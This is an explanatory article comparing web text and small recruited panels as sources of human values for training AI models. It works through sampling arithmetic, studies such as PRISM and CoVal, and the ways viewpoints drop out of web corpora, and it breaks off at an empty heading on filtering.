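# Breadth of viewpoints in web text versus proportional representation in small panels as sources of values for AI

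## What is being compared, and what does "representative" mean?

Developers who want an AI system to respect human values need a source of information about what people value. One candidate is a web corpus, a large collection of website text that developers gather and filter to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Another is a panel, a group of usually a few hundred or a few thousand people whom an organiser recruits to state, rate or vote on values. A corpus holds the words of far more people than any panel could include, some of them with marginal or dissenting viewpoints. A viewpoint here is a position on a moral or political question together with the reasons people give for it. A panel's organiser, however, can choose members so that each group's share of the panel roughly matches its share of the country's population. People may call either source "representative", but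 they mean different things by it.

### How developers make a web corpus

Building a corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each one. Other software strips out menus and advertisements to leave the text. Developers then filter the text by keeping the languages they want, dropping pages with words on a blocklist, and using rules or a trained classifier to remove whatever looks like spam or poor writing. Next they deduplicate it, deleting repeated pages and passages. Finally, they add books, encyclopedias, computer code and other material, and decide how often each kind will appear during training.

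These steps affect viewpoints differently. A site that the crawler never reaches is missing from the data, and a filter that rejects a small forum removes whatever only its members were saying. Studies of filtering find that such losses are uneven. Deduplication and mixing mostly change how much of the data each viewpoint makes up. After deduplication, a slogan repeated word for word on ten thousand pages may count for little more than an argument that someone posted once. The units throughout are documents rather than people, so a daily blogger contributes hundreds of times as much as an occasional commenter, and a person who never posts contributes nothing.

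### How organisers recruit a panel

In random selection, the organiser draws names by lot from a list of the population, such as an address register, so each person on the list has a known chance of selection. This prevents the organiser's preferences from influencing who is invited, but refusals can still skew the panel, since people who decline may differ from people who accept.

Quotas are a cheaper substitute. The organiser sets target numbers for groups, by age or region for example, and recruiters look for people until they have filled each target. This balances the panel only on the features the organiser chose. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), a history of the term, Chasalow and Levy report that George Gallup's early opinion polls worked this way. They cite the historian Sarah Igo's finding that those polls undersampled African Americans,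 immigrants, women and people with low incomes, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' picture of a likely voter.

Other panels consist of volunteers. Chasalow and Levy describe an early case from 1862, when the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were chosen because they were supposed to know more than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and from then on it mattered a good deal whether the farmers were typical. Web authors can likewise serve as examples, by setting out their own beliefs, or as spokesmen, by describing, fairly or not, what other people believe.

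### How a model takes up values from each source

A language model learns from a corpus by predicting text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes language models as very large neural networks "trained to predict the next word in a sequence". The procedure doesn't mark passages as wise or foolish, so the network learns to continue a sermon or an angry comment thread in the manner of each. Where the opening words leave the viewpoint open, an ideal predictor would give each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the text, which is why shares of text matter. Researchers call a model trained only on text prediction a base model.

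A panel's judgements normally enter later, in post-training, when developers use demonstrations, preference comparisons or rewards to shape how a model answers. Panel members might write sample answers, choose the better of two answers, or vote on written rules. Developers then use these judgements to train the model. For example, they may fit a second model to predict which answer the members would prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted scores.

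A panel corrects a model that has already learned language and an initial set of attitudes from text, so it does not fully replace the corpus. The two sides disagree about which source should determine the values the finished model acts on. The answer depends partly on how training treats rare views, because a model may not retain everything in its training data.

### The miniature and the ark

Disputes over what "representative" means predate computing. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could study part of the population instead of the whole. He claimed that a good sample would be an "approximate miniature" of the country, with its extremes as well as its averages. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, his critics mainly objected that he could not justify conclusions about people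 he had not observed. Chasalow and Levy show that Kiær chose one sample using arbitrary features, such as the first letter of a surname, to keep anyone's preferences out of the choice, and another by matching districts to census figures on industry and geography.

Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper, which helped found modern sampling theory, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. He considered a method representative if it supports sound estimates with known precision. A single draw can still be lopsided, and the statistician Frederick Stephan wrote in 1939 that the method's reliability is small comfort to the "victim of a poor draw". Neyman's theory also permits unequal chances of selection. An organiser can recruit extra members of a small group and reduce their weight afterwards, as long as she knows what the chances were. Web text can't be adjusted this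 way because nobody knows the corresponding chances for each page.

By the 1970s, "representative" had so many uses that the American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers to sort them out. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses that Kruskal and Mosteller identified in 1979. Writers may call a sample representative merely to praise it, or they may use the word loosely and specify the sampling method later. They may also mean that no selective force shaped the sample, that it is a miniature of the population, that its members are typical or ideal cases, or that it covers the population's variety. *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online statistics text, counts nine definitions across the series of papers and reports that all nine were in common use.

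Two meanings of "representative" matter in comparing web text with panels, the miniature and coverage. In a miniature, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname "the model train set", groups have the same relative sizes in the sample as in the population. Coverage, which they nickname "Noah's Ark", requires at least one case from every relevant part of the population, but the proportions need not match. Applied to values, coverage is the extent to which a source contains each viewpoint in the population at least once. A viewpoint has proportional weight when its influence matches the share of people who hold it. An anthology with one essay for each position in a debate has full coverage, even though it ignores how many people hold each position. A panel of a hundred people that is an exact miniature of the population keeps the proportions but leaves out a view that one person in a thousand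 holds.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard test whether a sample is a miniature of the population by measuring the distance between the two distributions, where zero is a perfect match. They measure coverage with diversity measures such as Shannon entropy, −Σ *s*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the share of the sample in group *i*. Entropy is highest when every group has an equal share of the sample, so if the population has one large group and several small ones, a sample cannot both match it perfectly and have the highest possible entropy.

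They used US census data from California to measure how each choice affected a model that predicts people's incomes from features such as age, education and race. From about 156,500 training records they drew samples of about 31,300. The miniature kept the state's proportions across 54 combinations of age, sex and race. One of the two coverage samples favoured people whose records had few close neighbours in the data. A linear model trained on the miniature had a mean squared error of 0.7915, almost the same as a model trained on all the records (0.7912), while this coverage sample gave 0.8321, about 5% worse. But the coverage sample gave a smaller gap between the predicted incomes of White residents and Native American residents, who made up 0.9% of the data (0.1637, against 0.2401 for the miniature). The second coverage method, which picks records that differ from one another as much as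 possible, fell between the other two samples on both error (0.7989) and gap (0.2144). Income records are not moral views, and equal predictions are only one standard of fairness, so the figures do not transfer. They do show that the chosen meaning of "representative" affects a model even when both samples come from the same people and are the same size.

AI researchers mostly use "representative" to mean coverage, where a sample includes the variety found in a population, and less often to mean a miniature, where it also keeps the population's proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced datasets in a 2021 track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and found the notion of coverage in 61% and the miniature in 14%. For 32 papers at ICCV, a computer vision conference, the figures were 84% and 31%. (A paper could use several notions.) Chasalow and Levy note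 that the word is also ambiguous in calls for public participation in AI, where it may mean a variety of perspectives, shares in proportion to some population, or deliberate over-representation of people who have long been ignored.

Anyone building a miniature of a population must also choose which features it should reproduce. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble a congress of all humanity and cannot decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, for Uruguayans or for men with red beards. A panel's organiser can match members to the census on age and sex, but no census records moral viewpoints, and a panel with perfect demographic proportions may still have the wrong mix of opinions. Random selection needs no list of features, but it matches the population only on average over many draws.

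### The case for breadth and the reply

The strongest case for breadth starts from the fact that omissions are harder to repair than imbalances. If a view appears in the source at a fifth of its proper share, someone can give it five times the weight, but reweighting cannot restore a missing view, and a panel's organiser may never learn that it is missing. The web also preserves the words of people who would never join a panel, including those who write under pseudonyms because their views are unwelcome at home. It often records their reasons at length, where a survey might record only a tick in a box.

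No prominent author seems to defend the claim in exactly this form. The nearest is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour, which Russell takes to include requests and artifacts as well as choices. In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell predicted that machines would soon have read everything "the human race has ever written", and his lecture slides point to vast amounts of evidence about how people behave and about their attitudes to that behaviour. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he explains that a machine could use the wealth of information in books to build a general prior about human preferences,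 then refine that prior as it learned about a particular person.

The best argument for breadth comes from Russell's use of the word "prior", though in these passages he doesn't compare text with a panel or make any special claim for minority views. In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the set of probabilities a learner holds before seeing the evidence at hand. The updated probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so evidence can raise a probability that starts too low but not one that starts at zero. Russell's result that such a machine is of non-negative value to people therefore depends on assumptions about the prior's bias and its "support", meaning the range of possibilities that have some probability. Breadth provides the support. But correcting a probability that starts too low takes later evidence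 about the person the machine serves, and a system that settles one policy for millions of people may get little of it.

Defenders of panels reply that a minority view may appear on the web and still have almost no effect on a model that learns to reproduce the web's proportions. Those proportions depend on who has the time, internet access and confidence to publish, and adding more text from the same writers repeats the same skew. A corpus's errors are therefore systematic and mostly of unknown size, whereas a random panel's errors come from chance, so an organiser can calculate their likely size and reduce them by recruiting more members.

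Gallup made an early version of this argument. According to Chasalow and Levy, after the *Literary Digest* magazine's enormous poll on the 1936 US presidential election failed, he blamed the magazine for focusing on the number of respondents at the expense of the cross-section. Some statisticians and social scientists have since raised the same concern about "big data". Even Russell concedes part of the argument, saying at the end of his 2017 talk that books are "very biased".

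Chasalow and Levy point out that a model may perform worse for small groups even when its data contain them in exact proportion, because a small share can supply too few examples to learn from. Likewise, a small group's proportional share of a small panel may be one person, who may not argue the group's view well.

### View C

Suppose that one in 500 people holds a certain moral view. A random panel of 500 would include one such person on average. But each member has a 0.998 chance of not holding the view, so the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%.

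Suppose also that developers have 10 million web documents on the question that C answers. If holders of C wrote as much as everyone else, about 20,000 of those documents would state C. If they write only a quarter as much, about 5,000 would, or 0.05% of the total.

| | Random panel of 500 | 10 million relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected statements of C | 1 | about 5,000 |
| Chance that C is absent | about 37% | close to zero, if filters spare it |
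| C's share of the source | 0.2% on average | 0.05% |
| Share compared with C's share of people | equal on average | one quarter |

The table offers support for both sides. The panel may miss C, while the web contains it at a quarter of its proper weight. The panel's share for C is an average, because no single panel of 500 can give C a share between zero and 0.2%. An equal-vote panel therefore represents a view this rare proportionally only over many draws, but a developer who convenes one panel gets one draw.

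The figures for both sources are optimistic. The 5,000 documents might come from a few prolific authors, or from opponents who describe C to mock it, and one filtering rule could delete most of them if they are on a single site. The panel's 37% assumes that everyone selected agrees to serve. If people can refuse, the panel has the same kind of skew as the web. For example, if holders of C were half as likely as others to accept, a panel of 500 would miss the view about 61% of the time and would under-represent it by half on average.

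## Which viewpoints would a panel of a few hundred people miss?

The 37% chance of missing view C is one case of a formula that works for any view and any size of random panel. If a share *p* of the population holds the view and the organiser draws *n* people independently, the chance that all of them lack it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives the chance that a random panel includes nobody who holds a given view. This chance does not depend on the country's population, as long as the panel is a tiny fraction of it. A panel of 500 is as likely to miss a view held by 1% of people in Luxembourg as in India.

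| Panel size | *p* = 5% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.9% | 66.9% | 81.8% | 96.1% |
| 500 | under 0.001% | 0.7% | 8.2% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.005% |

A panel of 500 will almost certainly include someone with a view that one person in twenty holds, but it will usually miss a view that one in a thousand holds. Doubling the panel squares the chance of a miss, which reduces it by a larger proportion when it is already small. The chance falls from 8.2% to 0.7% for a view held by 0.5% of people, but only from 60.6% to 36.8% for a view held by 0.1%.

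A panel needs about 3/*p* members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds a given view, where *p* is the share of the population that holds it and is small. A panel of *n* people has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including no holders, and setting this to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*. The panel therefore needs about 300 people for a view held by 1% of the population, 600 for 0.5% and 3,000 for 0.1%. A panel of 500 reliably includes only views that at least 0.6% of people hold. In a country with 50 million adults, nearly 300,000 people could share a view that falls below that threshold.

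The rule applies to one view at a time, and a population has many rare views. Suppose 100 views on various questions are each held by 0.5% of the population. A random panel of 500 would miss about eight of them on average. To have a 95% chance of including all 100, the organiser would need about 1,500 people, compared with 600 for a single view.

### Why one holder may not be enough

The table counts a view as present if at least one panel member holds it, even if that person explains it badly. At *p* = 0.5%, a panel of 500 has 2.5 holders on average, but the number varies widely between draws. There is an 8% chance of no holders, a 20% chance of one, a 26% chance of two, and about a 46% chance of three or more. For a 95% chance of at least three, *n* must be about 6.3/*p*, or roughly 1,260 people for this view.

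A panel can also include members of a minority group but miss a viewpoint within it. Suppose 5% of a country belongs to a minority religion, so that a random panel of 500 would have about 25 of its members. If a fifth of the religion's members are women over 55, and one in five of those women disagrees with the rest about divorce, the panel would have on average five of these women and one dissenter. The dissenters make up 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of the population, the same share as view C, so the panel has a 37% chance of including none of them. Anyone reading a summary of the panel's membership would see 25 people from the religion and might well conclude that its views were covered.

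### Estimating how much a panel has missed

An organiser can't list the views that nobody on her panel stated, but she can estimate what share of people hold them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a simple form of it, which estimates the share of the population made up of unseen items by dividing the number of items that appeared exactly once in the sample by the sample size.

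Suppose each of 500 members states one position on euthanasia, with a reason. The organiser sorts the answers into distinct views and finds 20 that only one person stated. The estimated share of the population holding a view that no member stated is then 20/500, or about 4%.

This works because a panel member picked at random is, like any new person, a random draw from the population. The other 499 members missed her view only if she alone stated it, which is true of 20 of the 500 members. So 4% is a fair estimate of the chance that a new person would bring a view the 499 had missed. The estimate is very slightly too high for the full panel, because 500 people miss a little less than 499 do.

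The method is also rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*, where *n* is the number of people sampled. With 500 people, that is a root-mean-square error of about 3.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 4% in the example. With 10,000 people, it is about 0.8 points.

When there are few rare views, the method can fail badly. Suppose C is the only rare view on a question, and everyone else holds one of a few common views. If the panel missed C, no view would have exactly one holder, so the organiser would estimate the unseen share at zero. If exactly one member held C, the organiser would estimate the unseen share at 0.2%, although no view was missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator gets the unseen share right in relative terms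 for every population, even with very large samples, so a user has to assume something about how common the views are.

The figure is also only a total, a limitation that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes in this whole line of results. An unseen 4% might be 40 views at 0.1% each or 400 at 0.01%, and the organiser learns nothing about what they are. The figure also depends on how finely she sorts the answers. If she treats every difference in reasoning as a new view, many more views will have a single holder. Still, the count takes almost no work, and an organiser could use it to notice that her panel was far too small for the variety of answers she was getting.

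### Whom developers and researchers have asked

The calculations so far apply to randomly selected panels. But AI developers and researchers have collected judgements mostly from contractors or people who volunteered online for paid work.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's demonstrations and rankings of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors were hired for this through Upwork and Scale AI. About two times in three, a random group of 40 would include nobody who held a view shared by 1% of the population, but this group was not random. The researchers chose applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements about sensitive speech and about which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This makes it harder for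 people with unusual views to be selected. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older.

Even a dissenter who passed the screening test had limited influence. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to just one contractor each, so her opinion counted only on the items she was assigned. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the group was clearly not representative of everyone who would use the models. To check whether its preferences were unusual, they recruited a second set of contractors, who took no screening test, and found that they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. This result is reassuring about everyday requests such as summaries and stories, which made up most of the data, but it is weak evidence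 about moral questions on which a small minority disagrees with everyone else.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) then recruited a much larger and more varied group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, with 1,500 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants described their values, then talked with 21 language models and rated the answers as they went. For the UK and the US, the researchers sought samples of 300 that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

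The participants were born in 75 countries, but nearly half lived in the UK or the US. Nine were born in India and four in China, and none lived in either country. There were 31 Muslims, five Hindus, 21 non-binary people and eight people who described themselves as Indigenous. Of the people in the "Middle East" category, 94% came from Israel. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and all were active internet users, so people missing from the web were likely to be missing from the panel too.

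PRISM also shows that a group label reveals little about a person's views. The researchers tested whether traits such as gender, age and religion predicted which topics people raised, and only 11% of the relationships were statistically significant. When people from different backgrounds asked the same question, such as whether God exists, they still differed individually in the answers they liked. The researchers had too few people to test most combinations of traits. A study with five Hindus can hardly detect a disagreement among them.

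In one of PRISM's experiments, Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the UK and US samples, let each group choose the language model it rated highest, and measured how much other participants liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. The researchers also drew groups of 100 White participants. In the US sample, these groups' choices seemed to suit the population as a whole at least as well as representative groups' choices did, but they suited non-White participants less, a difference that an average over the whole population can hide.

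In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests and explain their choices (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the US, and everyone had to read English, though they could write their reasons in their own language. The panel was about the same size as the one Anthropic consulted when it asked Americans to help write rules for its chatbot.

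A random sample of a thousand people would include most views held by more than 0.3% of the population, if everyone answered every question. But each person in this survey saw at most 20 of about 1,000 requests. *CoVal*, a dataset that OpenAI researchers made from the same survey, has an average of about 17 participants per request (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), so on any one contested question the survey was closer to a focus group than to a poll of a thousand people. Seventeen random people have a 42% chance of including nobody with a view held by 5% of the population, and a 17% chance of missing a view held by 10%.

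Some views that reached OpenAI dropped out later. For its changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI concentrated on preferences "shared across the crowd", and it did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. *CoVal* keeps more of the disagreement. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, and the full version retains about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short list omits a request, found in the full list, for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the group.

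### What refusals do to the arithmetic

Refusals could raise the chance of missing view C from 37% to 61%. Suppose holders of a rare view are *r* times as likely as other people to accept an invitation. If the view's share of the population is *p*, its share among those who accept is roughly *rp*, so the panel needs about 3/(*rp*) people to have a 95% chance of including at least one holder. With *r* at one half, a panel of 500 would miss a view held by 1% of people about 8% of the time instead of 0.7%, and a view held by 0.5% about 29% of the time instead of 8%. If all the holders refuse, no number of invitations will help. People who believe that AI companies should not collect people's values, for example, are presumably less likely than most to fill in an AI company's survey.

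Meeting in person takes more time and effort, so this kind of loss can be greater for panels that do so. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI that met over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, then chose 40 from those who said they were interested, aiming for a mix of cantons, ages, education levels and degrees of interest in politics. EPFL AI Center says the panel was as diverse and representative as practical constraints allowed, since members had to attend for four full days. People could drop out by not answering the survey or by showing no interest in the assembly. If people with a particular view were half as likely as others to get through each stage, *r* would be a quarter, and a random panel would need about 1,200 people to reliably include a view held by 1% of the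 population.

Repeated use shrinks a panel further. Researchers at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere invited PRISM's 1,500 original participants back after two years for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and 530 took part. The number of Muslims fell from 31 to eight, of non-binary people from 21 to five, and of Hindus from five to two. About 35% of the whole group returned, compared with 26% of Muslims and 24% of non-binary people. Chance could easily explain these gaps because the groups are so small, but the follow-up still has the current views of only two Hindu participants.

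### Recruiting more people from small groups

Statisticians usually address this with stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and draws a set number of people from each. Drawing from each group in proportion to its size does little to ensure that rare views are included. In the earlier example, 4% of the minority religion's members were older women with the dissenting view on divorce. Guaranteeing the religion its proportional 25 seats lowers the chance of missing all of these women from 37% to 36%.

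If the organiser over-recruits from the religion, giving it 100 of the 500 seats, the chance that the panel includes no dissenters falls to 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. To restore the correct proportions in the overall results, she counts each of those 100 people as a quarter of a person and each of the other 400 as about 1.19. This weighting loses some precision. For questions on which the religion makes no difference, the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate, is about 438. That seems a small loss in exchange for hearing from four times as many members of the group.

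Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a 2025 consultation on AI regulation with 202 people from across the US. The organisers brought in another 52 from Colorado because the discussion was about that state's AI law. Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population, so the national sample alone would probably have included three or four Coloradans.

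To over-recruit a group, though, the organiser must know which group to choose and be able to find its members. Coloradans are easy to identify, but there is no register of people who think it is wrong to have children. If those people are scattered evenly across regions, ages and religions, extra seats for any region, age group or religion will not raise the chance of including one. There are also legal and practical limits. Ouyang and colleagues say that they could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. PRISM's researchers could set quotas for each country, but could fill them only from Prolific's participants there.

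Simulated people are a poor source of the views a panel is missing, because simulation reproduces averages better than unusual views. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant, using the person's earlier profile, and judge the same four models. The simulated group ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real one. But it matched individual judgements much less well than the participants' own consistency would allow, it raised different topics, and its members were far more alike than the real people.

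### Asking about other people's views

A panel can report views that none of its members holds. Suppose each member of a panel of 40 knows 20 other people well enough to describe their moral opinions. Together, the members could then describe the opinions of up to 840 people, including themselves. If those people were a random sample, the chance that none of them held view C would be 19%, compared with 92% for the 40 members alone.

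The real improvement would be smaller. Friends tend to think alike and members' circles may overlap, so the 840 would cover less variety than a random sample of that size. People also hide unpopular opinions from their friends, and the organiser most wants to find those opinions. Second-hand reports can also be inaccurate, a concern that led American officials in the 1920s to ask farmers about their own farms instead of their neighbours'. A member who dislikes a view may describe it poorly. Second-hand reports are therefore probably better for discovering that a view exists than for describing it, and the organiser can then look for someone who holds it.

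PRISM included a mild form of this. It asked participants to spend some of their conversations on topics that people in their own community, culture or country would disagree about, which produced many conversations about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. But a participant could raise such a topic without describing the other side. OpenAI's survey instead used a language model to write answers from several points of view, then showed them to participants. Panel members can judge an argument that none of them holds if someone has thought to include it, but a majority may still vote it down.

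Panels of any size also have the advantage that an organiser can ask a member what she meant, whether her view would change if the facts were different, and which compromise she could live with. Whoever wrote a web page may be anonymous or dead, and so impossible to ask. For a rare view, a member's answers could be more useful than another thousand documents, because a short comment online often leaves out the reasons a developer would need to apply the view to a new case.

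Follow-up work on *CoVal* suggests that the first answer people give is often incomplete. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants, added 297 new ones, and asked them to rank new responses to some of the same requests. When the criteria from the first round favoured one response over another, participants preferred that response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among participants explains part of the shortfall, but the written criteria still left much of what an individual preferred unexplained, and the organisers could learn this only by asking people again.

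## Whose views reach the training text, and whose do not?

In the example of view C, its holders' words reach a web corpus at a quarter of the usual rate. Several moderate losses in a row can produce a shortfall that large. To enter the corpus, a viewpoint needs holders who have internet access, who post, who write in a language the developers want, whose pages the crawler visits, and whose pages pass the filters. The rates in this table are invented, and each compares holders of C with everyone else at the same stage.

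| Stage | Rate relative to other people | Documents that state C |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | | 20,000 |
| Internet access | 0.9 | 18,000 |
| Willingness to post | 0.6 | 10,800 |
| Language | 0.9 | 9,720 |
| Crawling | 0.8 | 7,776 |
| Filtering | 0.65 | 5,054 |

Each stage removes less than half of the documents that reach it, but together the stages remove three quarters. If any stage let no documents through, the view would disappear entirely. The stage where the loss happens also matters, because developers can change their own filter to recover a page it rejected but cannot recover an argument that nobody wrote down.

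### Access and posting

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument against treating the web as a cross-section of humanity. The paper argues that the size of a web dataset does not guarantee a diversity of views, though it grants that the internet is large and varied. The range of voices narrows with who has internet access, who posts, which pages are crawled and how the text is filtered, and at each step people with dominant views are more likely to remain.

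Internet access is uneven, so web data over-represent younger people and people in developed countries. Relying on particular sites narrows the range further. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gives slightly different Pew figures for the same year, 71% and 59%, and adds that 43% of users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. Most of these users did not write the pages in GPT-2's training data, but their links and votes decided which pages went in. Wikipedia's contributors do write its text, and surveys have found that between 8.8% and 15% of them are women or girls.

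Anyone can open an account on sites such as Twitter, but some people have stronger reasons to leave. Bender and colleagues describe research that documented cases of Twitter suspending people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Those who reported harassment included domestic abuse victims, immigrants, trans people and disabled people. When they stop posting, the site's later text contains fewer of their views, and the remaining users shape the site to suit themselves.

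Even among people who stay, a relatively small number write most of the text, as Gururangan and colleagues note of Wikipedia. Suppose that a forum has 1,000 users, that 100 of them write 80% of the posts, that ten users hold an unusual view, and that opinions have nothing to do with how much people post. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is a heavy poster, and the view then gets about 0.2% of the posts instead of 1%. If exactly one of them is a heavy poster, the view gets its proportional 1%, but one person writes four fifths of those posts, so the corpus mostly contains that person's version of the view. The forum's effective sample size is about 155.

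Bender and colleagues say that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English-language training data than in the US and UK populations. Their evidence for this mostly concerns who takes part online, not how common each opinion is in the text. Demographics are only a rough guide to opinion. Reddit's users, for example, were disproportionately young men but leaned liberal. If the claim is right, it complicates the reply that marginal views are always outweighed on the web. Most people reject white supremacism, so its over-representation would mean that a marginal view can gain weight online when its holders post a great deal and drive others away.

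### Speakers and text

Language can keep a viewpoint out of the training text even when its holders write often. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compare Javanese and Icelandic. They give at least 68 million speakers of Javanese and between about 320,000 and 350,000 of Icelandic, depending on the version of the paper. Ravindranath and Cohn (2014) put Javanese at over 80 million. By any of these figures, there are roughly 200 or more Javanese speakers for every Icelandic speaker. Yet Khanna and Li report that Icelandic has a substantial digital footprint, while a search for Javanese content on the platforms that supply training text finds very little.

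They also scored 7,613 languages on "vitality", which combines the number of speakers with how well the language passes between generations, and on presence in web pages, Wikipedia, datasets, models and archives. About 2,000 languages, or 27%, were above the median for vitality and below the median for online presence. The 27% is best read as approximate, because the shares of the paper's four categories add up to 102%. A later passage describes the 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers between them. This is more cautious than the paper's opening, which calls them languages with millions of speakers, something that above-median vitality does not guarantee.

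English was the language of 49.6% of websites in February 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Its share rose from 55.6% in January 2015 to 63.6% in 2022, then fell. These figures count websites, so they do not show how much text each language has. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* gives each language's share of pages in a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive many developers use. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046%. Keenable generated this report automatically and labels its audit of sources incomplete, so the figures are weak evidence for anything more precise than the rough size of the gap between a language's speakers and its share of pages.

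People whose language is missing from the training text may still contribute their views in another language. Ravindranath and Cohn describe the great success of Indonesian as a national language, and a Javanese speaker may well argue about religion or marriage online in Indonesian. But people who write comfortably in a second language have often had more schooling than their neighbours. The text may therefore reflect the views of students and officials more than those of farmers, and some ideas may lose their usual supporting reasons and vocabulary in translation.

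Pages in small languages are also left out of training text because software mislabels them. A developer who wants Javanese text has to identify it first, and automatic language identification works poorly for languages with few training examples. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a test set for language identification in 109 languages. Common Crawl has also asked speakers of languages other than English to submit the addresses of sites they know, which it adds to the crawler's starting list. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, lists further work on language identification and under-represented languages. These efforts can recover existing pages, but not what Javanese speakers say only in conversation.

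### What the crawler visits

Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, studied Common Crawl by interviewing its staff and analyzing its public documents. The archive held more than 9.5 petabytes at the time, and over 80% of GPT-3's tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) came from it. Baack reports that Common Crawl rejects the frequent description of its archive as a copy of the internet, and says the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. Common Crawl does try to make every monthly snapshot "a representative and diverse sample", according to its statistics page.

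A crawler cannot visit everything, so its operators must decide which sites come first. Baack explains that Common Crawl gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, which puts small and isolated communities at a disadvantage. For example, Bender and colleagues describe how some older adults in the US and UK prefer blogs to social media for sensitive subjects, and discuss there in detail what counts as age discrimination. Few sites link to these blogs, so a crawler is less likely to find them. Site owners can also tell crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl obeys. A viewpoint may therefore be absent from the training text if its main forum blocks crawlers, even if many people hold it.

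Choosing pages by popularity concentrates a corpus further. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, and found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* contributed about 115,000 documents each. News sites quote dissenters and report on small groups, but editors and reporters choose and frame the quotations.

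Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, according to Baack. Their collections may have smaller gaps than Common Crawl's or just different ones, and outsiders have few ways to check.

### What the filters remove

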